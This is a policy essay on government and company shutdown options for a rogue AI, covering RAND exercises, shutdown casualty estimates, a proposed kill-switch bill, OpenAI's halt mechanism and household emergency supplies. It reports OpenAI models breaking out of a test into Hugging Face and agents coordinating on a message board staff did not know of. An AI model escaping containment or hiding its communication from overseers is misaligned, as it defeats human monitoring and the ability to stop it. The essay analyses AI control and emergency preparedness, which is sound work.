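*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025. Each time, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. In the first round, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that AI agents were acting on their own and spreading around the world.

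In all four exercises the players wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, whether they could switch off some without switching off all of them, or how a shutdown would affect the public. They said the United States had no plan for a shutdown and had not built the means to carry one out.

The players also wanted to know who was responsible before they chose a response. They wanted to prepare for war if China had launched the attack, but to work with China immediately to lock down networks if a rogue AI had done it. They did not think they could do both, but they found some measures worth taking in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

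These opinions came from a few dozen people in an invented scenario, so they are weak evidence about whether a shutdown would work. In the second round, the organizers also told the players that AI agents were responsible, which spared them the hardest part of verification. But the players' doubts about the government's readiness are believable, because officials have little reason to pretend they lack a plan.

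### How a shutdown could kill people

Without electricity, home oxygen machines, water pumps, heating and air conditioning stop working. In August 2003, a blackout left New York City without power for about a day. The researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths, or about 11 per million people, mostly from disease rather than accidents. At the same rate, a one-day blackout of the whole United States would kill about 3,800 people.

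Scaling up small numbers misled British planners in the 1930s, so the figure is only a rough guide. Multiplying it by the number of days would probably underestimate the total for a long shutdown, because hospital generators would run out of fuel and there would be no unaffected region to send help.

Cutting off computer networks would kill fewer people at first. But shops and pharmacies use networks to order stock and take payments, and Gruetzemacher warns that even a few days without them could cause severe shortages. He expects the most drastic shutdowns to disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Switching off a single AI model could also be dangerous if hospitals or power companies depended on it.

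Officials would have to weigh these deaths against a threat that might not be real. Let S be the number of people the shutdown would kill and D the number who would die if nobody stopped the AI system. Let q be the chance that the threat is real and the shutdown would end it. The order saves lives on average if

q × D > S, or q > S/D

If D is one million and S is 50,000, the order is worth giving once q is above 5 percent. But at just over 5 percent, about 19 in 20 such orders would kill 50,000 people needlessly, and few leaders would sign one. Most would probably wait until they were much more certain, and by then containment might be impossible.

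If backup power, food and medicine cut deaths from the shutdown to 5,000, the threshold falls to 0.5 percent. A president who was 20 percent sure would then be risking 5,000 lives, rather than 50,000, to save an average of 200,000. This is the best argument for Gruetzemacher's view that stockpiles make an emergency shutdown more usable. The main needs are fuel for generators at hospitals and waterworks, reserves of essential medicines, and a way to distribute food without computers. Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no country has acted on their work.

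A less deadly shutdown would also be easier to order by mistake, and a government could abuse the power by cutting off its critics. Players in two of the RAND exercises raised concerns about security and civil rights.

### Who could give the order

Nobody in the United States has clear authority to order a shutdown because of an AI system. A law written long before the internet lets the president close communications facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Another law lets the energy secretary issue orders to protect the power supply after the president declares a grid emergency, but its purpose is to keep electricity flowing. It is unclear whether either law would allow officials to turn off networks or power to stop an AI system.

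The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, would give the secretary of homeland security part of this power. Companies would have to be able to stop or shut down their most powerful AI systems, and the government could order a company to do so if the secretary determined that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents would include at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, but also an AI system concealing its actions from a monitor, even if no one had been hurt. The company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime or face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

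The bill covers much less than its name suggests. It applies only to companies that offer others AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. If someone downloads a powerful model and runs it privately, the secretary has no company to order to turn it off. The order also cannot apply to power grids or communications networks. In Gruetzemacher's terms, the bill therefore covers Class 0 and only part of Class 1.

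Two members of Congress introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, but the break-in began inside a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models escaped, but Congress would do better to write that into the bill, which was still in committee in late November.

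The bill also handles side effects awkwardly. The secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules for companies, but an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident. Requiring a quick check with hospitals and utilities before each order would be a simple improvement, as long as it couldn't delay the order by more than an hour or so.

No national order can stop an AI system that is also running abroad. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that existing international bodies prepare emergency procedures now rather than wait for a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. This would help governments coordinate, but the board itself could not shut down an AI system. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer,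 2025) examines measures that one country might take alone, including a global internet shutdown. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer considers a complete shutdown particularly difficult.

### What exists and what is only on paper

The most concrete measure so far is inside a single company, OpenAI, which described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. OpenAI can stop a model's output in its research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, which is the kind of circuit breaker Gruetzemacher recommends.

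A fast shutdown switch is only useful if staff know when to use it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had worked together for months and left each other notes on a message board that staff didn't know about. OpenAI said it had always closely monitored its agents, but only for the "highest risk workloads", and that it had since expanded its monitoring. In early September it described a process that gave staff 30 minutes to verify an automatic alert, and said it eventually aimed to make shutdown fully automatic. When staff have to verify an alert, the 35 seconds are a small part of the delay.

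| Stage | Built or tried | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring by AI companies, with serious gaps | Agreed warning signs and thresholds |
| Verification | Discussed in RAND's exercises | A government team that can analyze AI models quickly |
| Containment | OpenAI's halt mechanism | Government shutdown orders, splitting up national networks |
| Removing the threat | Little beyond ordinary cleanup after a hack | Specialized AI that hunts down other AI |
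| Recovery | Ordinary disaster recovery | Plans to restart a country after a deliberate shutdown |

### Three days of food and water

In October 2026 the British government updated its advice to households (Cabinet Office, *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared*, 2026). Its *Be Ready Checklist* (2026) recommends keeping three days' food that needs no cooking, three liters of drinking water per person per day, any essential medicines, a torch, a battery or wind-up radio, a charged power bank and some cash. The campaign website, *Are you emergency ready?*, lists cyberattacks among the dangers and explains that if people can manage for three days, help can reach those who need it most. Other European governments give similar advice. Sweden tells households to prepare for a week, and in 2025 the European Commission recommended at least three days.

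The supplies are fairly cheap, at about £120 for a family of four. The family needs 36 liters of water, which costs about £11 at 30 pence a liter. Three days of food at £4 per person per day adds £48, and a torch, radio, power bank and first-aid kit might cost £60. Many families already have some of these things, and they can eat the food before it expires and replace it. If all of Britain's roughly 28 million households started from nothing, they would spend about £3.4 billion.

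By early December the campaign was only six weeks old, so it was too soon to know how many people had followed the advice. In its guide *Be ready for emergencies*, the government says that some people will take only a few of the steps. Surveys may overstate how many are prepared, as the 1963 shelter survey probably did. But buying extra tins is much easier than building a shelter, so more people will probably do it.

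It is also unclear how much the supplies help. When most of Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours or more in April 2025, card payments and phone networks failed, and shops sold out of battery radios. People who already had cash and a radio were clearly better off. But the nursing researcher Tara Heagele reviewed the research on household disaster kits in 2016 and found a lack of evidence that they work. The benefits for most people are probably modest, because a healthy adult can usually get through a short blackout without a kit. The advice matters more for households that need daily medicine or baby formula, but these households may find it hardest to build up a reserve.

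Poorer people may not have the money or space for these supplies, as with home shelters in 1961. The checklist suggests donating spare items to others. The government could supply poorer households more reliably by giving the poorest fifth a £120 kit each, which would cost about £670 million.

### How much effort a household should make

In *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?* (2026), Ben Norman argues that personal preparation is worth about a week of work and a few hundred pounds. He expects it to help in "messy middle" scenarios, such as an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack on infrastructure, since it would be useless if AI killed everyone and unnecessary if life went on normally. He recommends one or two weeks' supplies, a reusable respirator for £20 to £40, better computer security, and a way for families to check that an urgent request for money really comes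 from a relative. After that, he thinks people should go back to helping prevent disasters.

This seems about right, because the first few days of supplies cover most ordinary outages, while a second month covers only very rare ones and costs far more to store. But Norman's argument leaves out the benefit to other people. If a third of Britons could manage for three days, the authorities would have over 20 million fewer people to feed at the start of an emergency. That is a good reason for governments to promote supplies even if each family gains little.

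Household supplies would also make a short shutdown of networks or power less deadly. But three days of supplies may not be enough. Gruetzemacher wants restrictions to stay in place until responders have removed the threat, and nobody knows how long that would take. Pringle reports that a Pentagon program aims to let every major American base run for 90 days without outside help.

### Judging the plans by the six questions

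| Question | Halt mechanisms at AI companies | National shutdown of networks or power | Household supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful if only partly built? | Yes, for each company's own models | Hardly | Yes |
| Useful if the catastrophe never comes? | Yes, in smaller incidents | Only the backups | Yes |
| Works without most people acting? | Yes | No | No |
| Keeps pace at a bearable cost? | Uncertain | Doubtful | Yes |
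| Tested, with a measurable result? | One reported speed | No | Hardly |
| Avoids provoking rivals or licensing risk? | Mostly | No | Yes |

Halt mechanisms look like a good investment because companies can practice using them every week at little cost. A company might cite its halt mechanism as a reason to run more dangerous experiments. That would be a mistake, because the mechanism only helps if someone notices the problem, and OpenAI failed to notice its agents' message board.

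A national shutdown is the plan most likely to repeat the problems of crisis relocation. It would need thousands of network and power companies to follow an order they have never practiced, and the public to endure the consequences for an unknown time. A partial shutdown might cause many deaths and still leave the AI system running. A rival could also mistake a shutdown for preparation for war, just as the Soviet Union might have misread an American evacuation. For example, if the United States suddenly cut its networks off from the world, China might suspect that an American cyberattack was coming.

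Household advice carries a smaller risk of the same kind. It is useful in itself, but a government could cite the leaflets as evidence of readiness while hospitals still lacked fuel for their generators.

Governments can reduce these risks by practicing small shutdowns first. A regulator could warn hospitals and utilities, have a company switch off one widely used AI model for an hour, and record what stopped working. The next test could last a day or disconnect one region from the wider network. Turning off one model for an hour is much easier than realistically rehearsing crisis relocation, which would have been enormously disruptive.
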